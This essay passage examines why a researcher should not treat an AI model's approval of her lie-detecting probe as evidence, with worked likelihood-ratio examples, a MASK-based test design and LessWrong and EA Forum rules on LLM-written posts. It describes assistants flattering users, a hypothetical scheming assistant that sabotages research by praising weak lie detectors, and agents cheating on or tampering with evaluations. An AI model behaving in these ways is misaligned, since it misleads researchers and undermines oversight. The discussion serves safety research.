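A researcher asks an assistant whether her idea makes sense. She thinks lies leave a trace inside a model that a probe can find. The assistant calls the idea compelling and explains the mechanism better than she did. Neither of them has looked inside a model yet, so the assistant could easily have written the same reply if lies left no such trace. Its approval therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it very weak evidence. A specific objection would be more useful, for example that a model might repeat a falsehood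 it has come to believe, in which case the probe would have no hidden truth to detect.

Next, she plans an experiment in which she will ask a model 1,000 factual questions, tell it to answer half truthfully and half falsely, and train the probe to distinguish the two kinds of answer. The assistant calls the design rigorous. But in tests by Ho and colleagues, the average model also approved most flawed plans. If her plan had a 10% chance of being sound before the assistant approved it, the approval would raise that chance only to about 12%.

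This plan has a serious flaw. Every lie follows an instruction to lie, so the probe may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. If the assistant mentions this, she can see for herself that the assistant is right. The assistant is more likely to mention it if she asks whether anything else differs between the two groups, since naming a type of flaw helped models in the Tampered ML study.

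Suppose the assistant doesn't mention it and she runs the experiment. The probe classifies 97% of new answers correctly, and the assistant says the results strongly support her theory. This approval may be the most misleading of all, because it comes with real data from an experiment that couldn't have refuted her idea. A probe that recognises instructions would also have scored about 97%.

To test the idea, she needs examples of a model lying without being told to. MASK, one of the benchmarks Chen and colleagues used, pressures models to give false answers to questions they can answer correctly. She can first ask each question neutrally and keep only those the model answers correctly every time. She then adds the pressure, sorts the answers into lies and honest answers, and applies the probe without retraining it.

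Before looking at the results, she writes down her prediction that the probe will flag at least 60% of the lies when set to flag 5% of the honest answers. These prompts contain no instructions to lie, so a probe that only detects such instructions should do far worse, and might flag lies no more often than honest answers.

She might think there is a 70% chance of reaching 60% if her idea is right, and a 7% chance if it is wrong. The 7% allows for the probe picking up something else, such as hesitant wording. Success would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise her idea's probability from 10% to 53%. Failure would lower it to about 3%. No reply from the assistant in the first three steps could have moved her estimate nearly as far in either direction, unless it contained an objection she could check.

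She can still spoil the test by repeating it. If she tries ten probes based on a wrong idea, and each has an independent 7% chance of passing, the chance that at least one will pass is 52%. She can guard against this by keeping a second benchmark untouched until she has chosen her final probe. Chen and colleagues did something similar for deception, letting the agents work with MASK but keeping another benchmark, DeceptionBench, hidden from them.

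Even a successful test would cover only the models she tried. She may mainly hope that the probe will catch a future model that tries to hide its lies, and the assistant's approval is again very weak evidence that it will. She can test part of this claim by rewarding a small model for lying without setting off the probe. If the small model learns this quickly, she should stop relying on the probe for models that have a reason to avoid it. If it doesn't, a more capable model might still succeed.

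### When the assistant judges proposals about systems like itself

A language model's account of its own workings isn't a reliable record of them. An alignment researcher could still be tempted to treat her assistant's opinion as inside information, because the assistant is a language model too, perhaps from the same family as the models she wants to monitor. If it responds that her probe would catch it lying, it may have pieced that answer together from papers about probes and from what she has said.

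An assistant could also have a reason to mislead a researcher. Carlsmith discusses scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues power, as a separate danger from flattery and honest mistakes. A scheming AI might sabotage research or deliberately underperform at it. If someone asked it about lie detectors, it would have a motive to praise weak ones and criticize strong ones.

Flattery pushes the likelihood ratio of an approval towards 1, but sabotage could push it below 1. Suppose a scheming assistant approves 50% of good detectors and 80% of bad ones. Its approval would have a likelihood ratio of 0.63, so it should lower a researcher's estimate of the chance that a detector is good from 10% to about 6%. A researcher who took it for ordinary approval would raise the estimate instead.

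This possibility is worth guarding against, but it doesn't describe how current assistants behave. The safety researcher who complained about Claude's overselling suspects it came from habits learned in training, and doesn't think the model was pursuing a hidden goal or sabotaging the work.

Models can also share blind spots without any bad intent, and the automated research study relied heavily on Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code and reviewed suspected cheating, and another Claude model ran and scored the audits. The 2.4% figure therefore counts only the cheating that Claude detected. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more strongly driven to raise its score might tamper with the evaluation.

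Researchers could test whether an assistant treats its own model family differently. They could take detection plans of known quality and write three versions of each, aimed at the assistant's own family, another company's models, and human fraudsters. The assistant shows no special bias if it distinguishes good plans from bad ones equally well in all three versions, but researchers should discount its verdicts on plans about its own family if it does worse on those. The assistant might recognise the test and behave differently in real use, so researchers still have reason to prefer experiments whose raw results they can read without its help.

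### What forums see

Many alignment proposals first appear on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, or on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. Readers there may be the first people other than the author to judge an idea she developed with a chatbot.

In 2025, the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10–20 new users a day were presenting themselves as case studies of an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to LLMs. A colleague's table suggested a recent average of about 8 a day, up from less than 1 in earlier periods. Raemon added that moderators had about 30 new users to process on a typical morning and rejected more than half, probably more than three quarters, for low-quality LLM writing. Some of the 30 were left over from earlier days, so probably fewer than 30 arrived each day.

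We can't tell from these numbers how common such illusions are among chatbot users. One reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post this kind of material, and all of them recommended LessWrong, so the forum probably receives far more of it than its size would suggest.

In a mid-2025 snapshot of LessWrong's *Moderation Log*, seven of the ten rejected posts displayed had broken the rule against work that relied heavily on an LLM. One presented a model of three-dimensional time. Another described a "Symbolic Cognitive System" that its author had built to reason more clearly with chatbots. A third opened with a note that the author had used ChatGPT only for editing and summaries, and that all the core arguments were the author's own.

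About eight months after the first report, Raemon was seeing fewer claims of awakened chatbots and more plausible-looking machine-learning experiments. The people posting them often said that they weren't experts but had made a good-faith effort to check their work. They usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting, and the moderators disagreed about whether a couple of the posts were legitimate. These posters are closer to the alignment researcher with the probe than to Brooks, and telling them apart from people with real results takes more expertise.

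Both forums have responded with rules about writing. In 2025, LessWrong banned AI text from first-time authors and told established ones to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. Since 2026, it has required authors to put any text that an LLM wrote or substantially edited in labelled blocks. Software rejects posts that seem to contain too much unlabelled AI writing. The main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. If they ask why she is so confident of a claim, she should be able to answer, but she may not be able to if an LLM chose the words.

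The EA Forum (2026) is less strict. Since July, it has used detection software to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and it lets readers decide what to do with them. Its moderators had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a few bullet points' worth of ideas, or none. They rejected a complete ban because some authors find LLMs very helpful for expressing their ideas.

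Some users fear that such rules shut out good work. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that he often dictates a draft, has Gemini turn it into prose and then edits the result. He thought LessWrong's rules, as written, would require him to label several of his popular posts in a way that readers would take as a sign of low quality. Moderators replied that the posts he listed were fine and that the software wouldn't have flagged them. They also said that authors, including highly rated ones, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they really stood behind text that an LLM had edited. They offered to check individual cases before publication.

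Another LessWrong user complained more generally that the rules create two hurdles for automated alignment research. Its author has to do good work and then persuade people to read it even though an AI wrote it. A moderator answered that current LLMs couldn't do such research cheaply enough to justify letting everything else in, and that when they could, the results would probably come from AI companies first. The study by Chen and colleagues fits the prediction about AI companies, but it also shows that the claim about current LLMs is already doubtful for work with a good benchmark.

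Experts could estimate how much good work the rules exclude by reviewing a random sample of rejected posts without knowing the moderators' decisions. LessWrong makes this possible by displaying rejected posts publicly. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that moderators rely on fallible judgement and often disagree, so others should be able to catch their mistakes.

The rules mostly concern who wrote the words, so they do little about self-validation illusions. LessWrong exempts arguments that an author developed with an LLM if she writes them up herself, and the EA Forum recommends asking an LLM for feedback on a draft. One EA Forum commenter objected that someone can follow an AI's faulty reasoning and describe it in their own words, while someone else checks every step but lets an AI write the text. Under these rules, only the second person's post would get a label.

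Feedback from a chatbot can still be useful before posting if it might lead the author not to post. A LessWrong commenter asked a chatbot what a particular kind of alignment researcher would think of a draft, and reported that the post was much better as a result and that they still hadn't published it. The researcher with the probe could get a chatbot's approval fifty times, write the proposal in her own words and post it on either forum without a label. Her readers would learn more if she told them which experiment could have refuted her proposal, whether she wrote down her prediction first, and how many probes she tried.
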